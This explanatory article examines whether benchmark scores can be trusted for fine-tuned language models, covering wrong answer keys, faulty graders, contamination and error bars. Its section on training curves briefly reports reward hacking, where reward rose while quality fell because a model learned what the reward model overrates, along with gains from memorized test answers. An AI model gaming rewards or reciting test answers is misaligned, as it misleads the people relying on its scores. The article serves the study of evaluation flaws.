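# Are the benchmarks reliable? Checking test data for errors, contamination and fit when evaluating fine-tuned language models

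## What a benchmark score is meant to show about a fine-tuned model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a way to score the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and a firm that has adapted a model for its own purposes will often check its benchmark score before deciding whether to release it to users. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST announced draft guidance in January 2026, describes such tests as a common measuring instrument, particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but says they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. The score measures performance on a few hundred or a few thousand test questions, but the firm needs to know how the model will handle questions its users have not asked yet. Inferring that from the score requires several assumptions, any of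 which can be false without affecting the score.

### The parts of a benchmark

Each question or task is an item. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods described below, gives a typical one: which of the following is the chemical symbol for sodium, with Na, S, N and Ca as options A to D. The answer key is whatever the benchmark treats as correct, here the letter A. For a programming task the key is usually a set of tests that the code must pass, and for an open-ended request it may be a record of which of two answers a person preferred. The grader turns the model's output into a score. It can be a program that looks for the right letter, a human, or another language model working from written criteria. In the simplest case

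score = items on which the grader accepts the output ÷ all items.

The prompt format, meaning the instructions and examples wrapped around the item, can affect a score considerably. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, told it to finish each multiple-choice answer with a set phrase containing the letter, so that a program could find it. A model that knows the symbol for sodium but replies in some other form may score nothing on that item. Lambert warns that formatting alone can lower a model's score from 60% to near zero. Some evaluators avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write anything, and marking the item right if the correct answer has the highest probability. Two published scores on the same benchmark may therefore have been measured in different ways.

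### How post-training changes a model

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may well list further questions about other capitals. Post-training is everything developers do to the model's weights after pre-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the classic method.

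They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labelers wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts in all. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers then ranked several of the model's own answers, and each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, one answer preferred and one rejected. From these the team trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single number. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties the numbers *r* of two answers A and B to the chance that a person prefers A:

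P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually maximize

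average reward − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point and a larger β holds the model closer to it. The procedure as a whole goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Fine-tuning can make people prefer a model's answers while lowering its benchmark scores, as happened with InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the drop by mixing pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning.

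A later method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a rule or test that checks whether an output is correct, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution to a maths problem. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with such rule-based rewards, and Türkoğlu (2026) writes in *Large Language Models* that its accuracy on the 2024 papers of a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

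Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses preference pairs, but without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model departs from a fixed reference copy.

Training recipes in 2026 combine many of these stages. Lambert reports that some laboratories train ten or more specialist models and then distil them into one. Each added stage brings its own data, which can include test questions.

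### From a higher score to a better model

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses RLHF to tune an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, to answer customers' questions. The bank tests the model before and after tuning, using a public benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions about personal finance. The score rises from 70% (350 correct answers) to 74% (370), and the bank concludes that the tuned model is better for its customers.

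Spelled out, the argument starts from the observation that the tuned model scored higher and needs five premises:

1. The answer keys are right, and the grader applies them correctly.
2. The difference between the two scores is larger than chance would readily produce.
3. The items were new to the model.
4. The benchmark measures the ability it names.
5. The test resembles the target use: the users, requests, interface and stakes for which the bank wants the model.

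Therefore the tuned model is better for that use.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form of such reasoning as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Their list divides the assumptions differently, by separating the steps from these items to similar ones, to other benchmarks, to the ability itself and to a decision. Borrowing an image from educational testing, they compare these steps to the spans of a bridge, where "a single failing span may invalidate the inference". A flawless answer key therefore does not make up for questions the model has already seen. Any one of the five premises can fail while the other four hold, and the score can still rise by 20 items without any benefit to the bank's customers.

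A flawed grader or answer key can raise a fine-tuned model's score even when its answers are no more useful. Suppose the grader accepts only a letter in parentheses. Before tuning, the model chose the right option on 20 items but wrote it out in words, so the grader rejected it. After RLHF, the model uses the accepted format and scores 20 points higher, but it knows no more about finance, and customers could already understand the old answers. Wrong answer keys can be more harmful. If 20 keys repeat a common misconception about overdrafts, and the bank's labelers share it and reward answers that repeat it, the score rises while the model's advice gets worse.

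**Noise.** The tuned version may score higher only because the 500 questions on the test happen to suit it. The two versions might do equally well over all the questions of this kind that anyone could write, and another 500 could show a tie or a small fall. Scores also vary between runs of the same test when the model samples its answers at random. Lambert cites evaluations of the open model Olmo 3, whose team found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of them with the setup unchanged. Those figures don't show that a four-point gain is safe, because repeated runs on the same questions don't measure how much the score depends on which questions were chosen.

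A benchmark score is assumed to come from test items that are new to the model. Suppose engineers gather tuning examples from the web and unknowingly include 20 benchmark items with their answers. The model then repeats those answers on the test, which helps customers only if they ask one of the same 20 questions. Exposure is the presence of test items or close variants in the training data. Contamination is exposure that breaks the assumption that the items are new, and it can take forms other than word-for-word copying.

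A fine-tuned model can score higher on a benchmark without gaining the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose the people who wrote a finance test tended to make the correct option the longest, an easy mistake in multiple-choice tests. The bank's labelers preferred thorough answers, so tuning made the model favour longer text, including longer options. Its score would rise even with a correct answer key and new questions, and the gain would reappear on a fresh set by the same writers, but the model would not have learned any finance. Psychologists say that such a test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what people take it to measure.

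Suppose the tuned model really does know more about personal finance. That improvement may still not help the bank's customers, who ask why a particular card charged them a fee, in half-sentences spread over several messages, and don't give the model four options to choose from. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, gives a similar example. It says that for a customer-facing application, the prompt format, style of interaction and complexity of the tasks should approximate real usage.

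There is evidence that public tasks can differ widely from real requests. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, and had labelers compare the results on prompts from OpenAI's customers. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a baseline trained by SFT alone, while the FLAN version won 29.8% and the T0 version 26.8%. The kinds of prompts customers wrote help to explain the difference, since 45.6% were requests to generate text and only 3.5% were requests to classify something. The experiment used the public tasks for training rather than testing, but a test made of similar tasks would presumably have favoured the models that did worse on customers' prompts.

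If a premise is false, the bank loses its reason for thinking the tuned model is better, though the model might still have improved by luck or for reasons the benchmark never tested. Even if all five premises are true, the better model may still be too poor to deploy, since a model with 74% accuracy gets 26% of such questions wrong. For decisions based on the score, Freiesleben and Zezulka add conditions about the costs and benefits of acting on it, fairness across groups of people, and harmful effects on the wider system.

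### Why the training curves cannot settle it

While the tuning runs, the bank's engineers watch three numbers: the training loss, the reward, and the benchmark score, which is measured at intervals. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues that all three can look normal even when a gain in the benchmark score is spurious. The loss falls as the model learns its training examples, whether or not test items are among them. The reward records how the reward model rates an answer, not where the answer came from. The benchmark score counts accepted outputs, so a recited answer counts as much as one the model works out, and contamination can raise the score just as real improvement does.

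The reward curve is weak evidence of quality because tuning directly optimizes the reward. Bajaj points to experiments in which, once a model had drifted far enough from its starting point, the reward kept rising while human-judged quality fell, because the model had learned to produce what the reward model overrates.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) defines a function E, which assigns to each candidate system the evidence the benchmark yields, and a function D, which assigns the deployment action that suits it. The evidence can decide the action only if any two systems with the same E also have the same D. The paper calls two systems with the same E but different D benchmark twins. For example, a bank model that has learned finance and one that has learned 20 answers are twins if both score 74%, because only the first is fit to serve customers. Telling them apart takes another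 kind of evidence, such as a search of the training data or a set of questions written after the training data were collected, because measuring the same score more often or more precisely will not separate them.

Benchmark scores have already misled researchers. Several groups reported that reinforcement learning improved models' mathematics even when the rewards were random or plainly wrong, which should teach a model nothing about mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) observes that the gains appeared mostly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on well-known public tests such as MATH-500, and seldom in other model families such as Meta's Llama. In its experiments with newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen before, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. The paper concludes that Qwen2.5's pre-training data probably included the public test questions.

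The Qwen2.5 case suggests that answers memorized in pre-training can affect the difference between the bank's two scores, even though both come from the same underlying model. Tuning can make a model more likely to produce an answer it had already memorized, so memorization may not raise both scores equally.

It is still unclear how much of the effect memory explains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) discusses work that tentatively attributes some smaller gains on the LiveMathBench test either to the model adapting to the expected answer format or to skills it already had but wasn't using. Lambert considers contamination of the base model a substantial confounder in much early RLVR research on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, but adds that nobody can prove exactly why those models behaved as they did.

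## Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

The bank's argument assumed that the answer keys are right and that the grader applies them correctly. People who have rechecked benchmark items one by one have found that both assumptions are often wrong. There are four kinds of fault, and they don't all change scores in the same direction.

A wrong key marks a false or inferior answer as correct, so a model that picks the better answer loses the point. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) gives the example of a question about business etiquette in Japan. The answer marked correct says that women there are expected to take the lead in meetings.

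An ambiguous item has more than one defensible answer, but its key lists only one. Another of Land and Bikel's examples is the question "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" Both candidate answers refuse to help, as though the user had asked about domestic violence. They differ mainly in wording, but the key marks one right and the other wrong.

Even with a good key, a grader may reject correct answers, like the bank's hypothetical grader that accepted only a letter in parentheses. It may also accept wrong ones. *Veritas* (2026), a study of the programs that grade AI agents, describes an evaluator for a genetics task that computed precision over the true genes only, so it did not penalize a model for also listing false ones.

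It can take expertise to tell a wrong answer key from an ambiguous item, and experts sometimes disagree. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic check two benchmarks that test whether a model can translate English sentences into logical formulas. The reviewers found wrong formulas in the keys of 42.5% of the FOLIO items they checked and 42% of the MALLS items. They found ambiguous sentences in 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items. Before discussing their differences, they disagreed about whether the key was correct on 9.1% of FOLIO items and about whether the sentence was ambiguous on 10.2%.

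### What a few wrong keys do to a score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, *e* the share of items with wrong keys, and *c* the chance that, on such an item, the model gives the very answer that the wrong key names. Then

measured score = a(1 − e) + ce.

The first term counts the points the model earns on items with correct keys, and the second counts the points it earns by giving the same wrong answer as the key. With a = 0.90, e = 0.06 and c = 0.05, the score is 0.846 + 0.003 = 0.849, so a model that answers 90% of items correctly scores about 85%.

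Wrong keys matter most near the top of the scale. This model, with a true accuracy of 90%, loses 15.1 points, and 5.7 of them (about 38%) are due to the keys. A model with a true accuracy of 50% and the same *c* also loses 5.7 points to the keys, but that is only about 11% of the 52.7 it loses in total. Wrong keys also make progress near the top look slower than it is. If the better model raises its true accuracy from 90% to 95%, it halves its mistakes, but its measured failures fall only from 15.1% to 10.4%. A perfect model would score 94%, and a model could score higher only by giving some wrong answers that match the keys.

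The score can also rise because of a change in *c* alone. In the overdraft example, *e* is 0.04 (20 keys out of 500), so if tuning raises *c* from 0 to 1, the score rises four points with no change in *a*.

The formula treats wrong keys as equally common among easy and hard items. In practice, they are concentrated among the items that strong models fail, because strong models eventually solve most correctly keyed items. A benchmark on which progress has stalled is therefore a good place to look for wrong keys.

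### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each item consists of a problem report from an open-source project and the project's code from before the repair. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and the grader runs hidden tests on the result. The programmers who made the original repair wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such items. It had three experts review each of 1,699 items and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

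By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, describes an audit of the 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details that the task had left open, in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems.

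The tests for one item from the pylint project are too narrow. A user wanted a diagramming tool to read Python's type hints. The original fix included a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The task description doesn't mention the name, so a working solution that names its function anything else crashes before any tests run. In an item from sympy, a mathematics library, the tests are too wide. The original change fixed three separate problems with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

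The 59.4% figure covers only the items OpenAI picked, where faulty tests were most likely to turn up, so it isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 items, or 16.4% of the 500 if all the others are sound. The selection also made it harder to find graders that accept wrong answers, because such graders produce passes and the engineers were looking mainly at failures.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of these tests and partly because models could recall some of the solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks with 731 public items, and later audited that benchmark too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates that audit to July 2026, five months after the recommendation.

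OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a benchmark with 731 tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored the code and ran tests, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of the faults, in which the task called for a single space but the hidden test accepted only two.

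This estimate could well be too low, because the 445 items that passed the filter were not reviewed in this way. But outsiders can't check the verdicts, because OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual items, as Ganhotra points out. OpenAI also had some interest in the outcome. According to The Decoder, its coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in one independent index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

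An outside study nevertheless reached a similar figure. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two language models from different companies the task description and the tests, and had them assess whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. An item counted as faulty only if both models flagged it. On items already known to be faulty or sound, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 35% of the public items in SWE-Bench Pro and 23% of the items in SWE-bench Verified.

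A patch may be wrong even if the test it failed is too strict. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the tests on the flagged Verified items and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed. Loosened tests can also pass bad patches, so the researchers had the model loosen tests on items that neither judge had flagged, where 29% of previously failed patches passed. The difference between the two figures is better evidence that the flagged tests were too strict than the 61% alone.

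### Graders that accept wrong answers

Tests that are too lenient are harder to notice because people seldom investigate a success. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write extra tests for code that the original tests never reached. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

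In one of their examples, the task was to change how the Django web framework hands a password to a database program. The original tests tried only passwords stored as text, so 25 patches passed that would fail on a password stored as a number. It is debatable whether those patches are wrong, because the task as Yu and colleagues summarize it doesn't mention such passwords. An engineer from OpenAI's audit might have called the new test too wide.

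Scores on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be too low or too high. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that accepting the patches that passed the relaxed tests would raise the top agents' scores by up to 12 points, while the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues lower them by 14.56 points on average. These corrections don't simply cancel out, because they apply to different patches and will favor some agents over others.

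Newer benchmarks have such faults too, although perhaps fewer. *Veritas* ran corrupted outputs through the official graders and confirmed that 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accept defective work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects in its own set of software tasks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The authors had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

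Benchmark builders often test a grader by running the reference solution through it, which shows only that one correct answer passes. A fuller check would also run correct answers written differently and answers with known mistakes, and would review a sample of the model's passes as well as its failures.

### When the key is a person's preference

You can check the symbol for sodium in a chemistry textbook, but there may be nothing to check a preference label against, because the label records someone's opinion.

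HH-RLHF is a collection of preference pairs from Anthropic, each attached to a conversation. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) checked the 8,552 pairs in its test set for labels that clash with those on similar conversations. A language model estimated the probability of the human's choice, first from the pair alone and then with a similar labelled pair as an example. The paper flagged the 450 pairs for which the examples had the most unusual effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and judged whether either label was reversed.

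Gemini confirmed 191 errors. Song and colleagues also ran the same comparisons with models from Meta and Anthropic. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38.

It's hard to say whether any of these numbers is close to the true total. Gemini faulted 31.5% of the flagged pairs, but also 18.4% of pairs drawn at random. At the latter rate, it would fault more than 1,500 pairs in the whole test set. Either the human labels are very noisy or Gemini faults too many pairs. All three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of the comparisons.

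"Error" can mean several things here. A labeler may have misread a reply or clicked the wrong button, or the label may break the instructions the labelers were given. Song and colleagues found cases in the training data where people had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Those labels may be errors of the second kind. But a labeler can also follow the instructions and sincerely prefer a reply that most people would not choose. If the benchmark is supposed to record what people prefer, that label isn't an error, and removing labels like it would make people seem to agree more than they do.

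There is some evidence for letting models overrule the human labelers. Song and colleagues had three other models choose between the replies. These disagreed with the human label about 37% of the time overall, but 73% to 83% of the time on the errors Gemini had confirmed. Where all three arbitrators had agreed, the figure was 87% to 95%. But all these models learned from much the same text and may share the same preferences, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Letting models rewrite the keys would also turn a test of agreement with people into a test of agreement with models.

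It seems reasonable to use models to flag labels for review and leave the decision to several people who haven't seen the models' verdicts. A model can do more when a reply contains a factual mistake, because people can check its argument. The dispute makes little difference to the overall score here. Song and colleagues had trained a model on the uncleaned data, and correcting the 191 labels raised its accuracy from 68.45% to 69.18%.

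### Finding bad keys from the pattern of answers

Land and Bikel find suspect answer keys before anyone reads the items, using item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. From a table of which models got which items right, it estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty together. On a sound item, the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. On an item with a wrong key it tends to fall, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which is then marked wrong.

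Their version of the theory gives the probability that a model matches the key as

floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(s(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *s* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The floor is the chance of a match for a very weak model and the ceiling is the chance for an arbitrarily strong one. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items that behaved normally. Then they fitted every item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and flagged those for which a ceiling of 0 explained the answers better.

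Suppose the weakest models match the key 25% of the time on a four-option question, while the strongest match it 2% of the time. Difficulty alone wouldn't produce that, since a model that finds a question too hard can still guess.

Land and Bikel applied the method to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, and it flagged 874 items, about 5%. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of these to be mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the unflagged items. It based its verdicts on other models' arguments for and against each key, so they are not independent of the answers strong models tend to give. The method can also wrongly flag questions that mislead strong models more often than weak ones. It flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Land and Bikel treat these as false alarms, but they had assumed from the start that the experts' keys were right.

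Many of the wrong answer keys came from older benchmarks, because builders copied the mistakes along with the questions. Others came from mechanical rules, such as one that accepts any reply in the right format.

A list of wrong keys can also help identify models that may have learned the keys. A model that works out its answers should usually fail these items, and a stronger model should fail them more often. Land and Bikel found that one high-scoring reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its *c* in the formula is therefore 0.40 higher, which would add 2.4 points to its score on a test with 6% wrong keys. Its training data included 40 million preference pairs from public collections, and some of the test items could have been among them. Alternatively, its developers may have tuned it towards the benchmark,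 or it may have learned the same rule of thumb that produced the bad labels. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### When a wrong key becomes a reward

Developers also use benchmark items for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a wrong key then teaches the model a wrong answer.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm this does. MedCalc-Bench tests models on medical risk scores that doctors calculate from a patient's notes. Its builders used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to do the arithmetic. In one item GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and one script counted part of a coma score twice. Some items had no valid answer, such as a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar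 was low.

Ye and colleagues had five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer from the notes without seeing the original key, and normally accepted a result when at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test keys were wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed items, in most cases without seeing either answer. The new keys matched the physicians' answers on 37 of these and the old keys on 10. However, only one physician judged each item, and physicians sometimes disagree. Regrading four leading models with the new keys raised their scores by 16 to 23 points.

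For the training experiment, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 4,593 items. Both runs used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt. The only difference was that one copy got its rewards from the original keys and the other from the new ones. Both copies started at 28% on the 50 items that the physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy with the new keys averaged 51.9% and the copy with the original keys averaged 38.4%.

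Those 50 items exaggerate the effect because Ye and colleagues chose them for disagreement between the old and new keys. On 887 test items the gap was 8.7 points, but they graded these with the new keys, which favours the copy trained on those keys. On other medical tests the gap was about one point. Most of the rewards for the copy trained on the original keys were right, and its score still rose by ten points, so an engineer who watched only that score would have had no reason to suspect the keys.

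Benchmarks closer to the bank's business have similar problems. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) report major errors in the answer keys of every data-extraction benchmark they examined. They had to clean up one built from financial news and company filings before using it. Both work for Cleanlab, and the paper presents the company's error-detection method.

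### Whether rankings survive

By the formula, wrong keys don't change the ranking of two models with the same *c*. The difference between their scores is their true difference times (1 − e), which is smaller but has the same sign. Flawed benchmarks are often defended on the grounds that errors hurt all models equally and so leave the ranking right, which is true in this case. If *c* differs, the worse model can score higher. With 6% wrong keys, a model with a true accuracy of 92% and a *c* of 0.02 scores 86.6%, while one with a true accuracy of 90% and a *c* of 0.40 scores 87.0%.

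Corrections change models' scores by different amounts. With the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues, the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified lost 16.6 points and the runner-up lost 12.0, so the runner-up took first place and the leader dropped to fifth. The top five had started within 2.4 points of one another, however, so small differences were enough to reorder them. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project that added tests and repaired the program that reads their results, changed 11 of the 45 positions on the same leaderboard. According to Land and Bikel, Gema and colleagues showed in 2025 that MMLU, for years a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had enough label errors to shift rankings.

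Even when the order survives, the distances may not. Brunello and colleagues tested three models on FOLIO with the original keys and with their corrected ones:

| Model | Original keys | Corrected keys | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B-it | 50.9% | 74.2% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | +13.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | +11.0 |

The order is the same in both columns, but Gemma's lead over Qwen grows from 3.4 points to 15.7. If the two models had been equally likely to match a wrong key, the original lead should have been about 9 points. Brunello and colleagues also corrected the vocabulary of logical symbols that they gave the models, which may explain some of the change. Still, someone choosing between these models on the original scores might have taken the cheaper one, thinking it was almost as good.

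The defence is fairly good for models whose scores are far apart, but the bank is comparing two versions of one model that are only four points apart. It helps that the two versions behave alike in most ways, but tuning may have changed the behaviour that a faulty key or grader rewards. To find out, the bank can check only the items that one version passed and the other failed, rather than all 500, because the difference between the two scores comes entirely from those items. There are at least 20 of them, and someone who knows personal finance could read them in an afternoon.

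## How large a difference must be before it means anything

Even with perfect answer keys and a perfect grader, the bank's tuned model might have scored four points higher by luck, either in the choice of questions or in the model's randomly sampled answers. The score can also depend on the random seed used in tuning, which fixes such things as the order of the training examples, because another seed would have produced a slightly different model. The engineers also picked one prompt format and one set of grader settings out of many reasonable ones, and a different choice could have changed the score.

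### The error bar on one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from all the questions of that kind that anyone could write. The bank cares about the model's accuracy over that whole imaginary pool, and the score is only an estimate of it. If *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score and its true accuracy, which is its accuracy over the whole pool of questions the test was drawn from. If the true accuracy is *p*, a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result, so halving it takes four times as many questions. With enough questions, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of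 the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

The bank's tuned model scored 74% on 500 questions, so its standard error is about 2.0 points and its 95% interval runs from about 70% to 78%. The interval is much wider on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest that developers often use to test reasoning, because each year's two papers have only 30 questions in total. A model that scores 50% on them has a standard error of 9.1 points and an interval from 32% to 68%, and a single question is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose by 62 points on the 2024 papers, which is far too much to be sampling error, but sampling error could easily produce a gain of five points.

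Even these intervals may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual method tends to understate the uncertainty, often badly, on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The paper recommends other methods for small tests, including Bayesian ones.

### Two models on the same questions

If two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the bank, that is √(2.05² + 1.96²), or about 2.8 points. The four-point gain is 1.4 times that, and its 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to 9.6. By this calculation, the bank can't rule out that tuning had no effect.

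But both versions answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores, and much of the effect would cancel out in the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. It counts +1 for each question that the tuned version gained, −1 for each that it lost, and 0 for the rest. Suppose tuning gained 60 questions and lost 40. Then

standard error = √(((gained + lost)/n − difference²)/n) = √((100/500 − 0.04²)/500) ≈ 0.020,

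or 2.0 points. The interval now runs from about 0.1 to 7.9. It excludes zero, so the verdict changes without a single new answer.

The result is borderline, though. A hundred flips of a fair coin would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly 5.7% of the time, slightly above the customary 5% limit. A decision to deploy shouldn't depend on which of two reasonable calculations the engineers prefer, so they would do better to test on more questions.

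Whether a gain is meaningful depends on how many questions changed result, as well as on the size of the gain. If tuning had gained 20 questions and lost none, the standard error would be only 0.9 points. Two unrelated models with the bank's scores would differ on about 202 questions, and pairing their results would not reduce the standard error.

The 60-to-40 split is fairly realistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one score. For the bank, both are about 2.0 points. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points to pass the 5% threshold without pairing, and by about 8 with pairing. If the evaluator also averages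 the scores of many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are typically enough.

### Repeated answers and related questions

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the randomness in the answers, but not the luck in which questions were chosen. Miller works out an example in which the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With *K* answers to each question, the variance of the score falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one answer. Two answers cut it by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

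Averaging 32 answers per question on a 30-question AIME test of this kind would lower the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.4. Reruns on the same 30 questions would typically differ from their average by only about 1.3 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similarly small standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points between runs on AIME 2024, with 32 answers averaged in each run.

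Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to stop the answers from varying. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a temperature of zero makes the model either always right or always wrong on each question. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions, so the total variance is the same as with one random answer per question.

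Questions that come in groups also carry less information than the same number of independent questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding the products of the deviations within each group to the variance. On DROP, this raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

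For groups of *m* questions whose results have a correlation of *r*, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. If the bank's 500 questions came from 100 customer stories with five questions each, and the gains and losses within a story had a correlation of 0.25, the paired standard error would rise from 2.0 back to 2.8 points. Several answers to one question also form a group, so evaluators should average them before computing the error. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles pairing and clustering.

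### Training seeds and prompts

The bank wants to know whether the specific model it plans to release beats the old one. The paired comparison tests this and doesn't need to account for the training seed. The seed matters when someone concludes that the tuning method works and will work again next quarter.

Researchers who have repeated training with new seeds report very different amounts of variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs with the same data, settings and benchmark was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually reflect. In *Consensus as Privileged Context*, three runs differed by only about 0.3 points. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports five runs of a new training method. Its gains had the same sign in every run on six mathematics tests, but on two small contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the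 spread between runs was as large as the gains. A team that can't do several runs therefore can't safely rely on another project's estimate of the variation.

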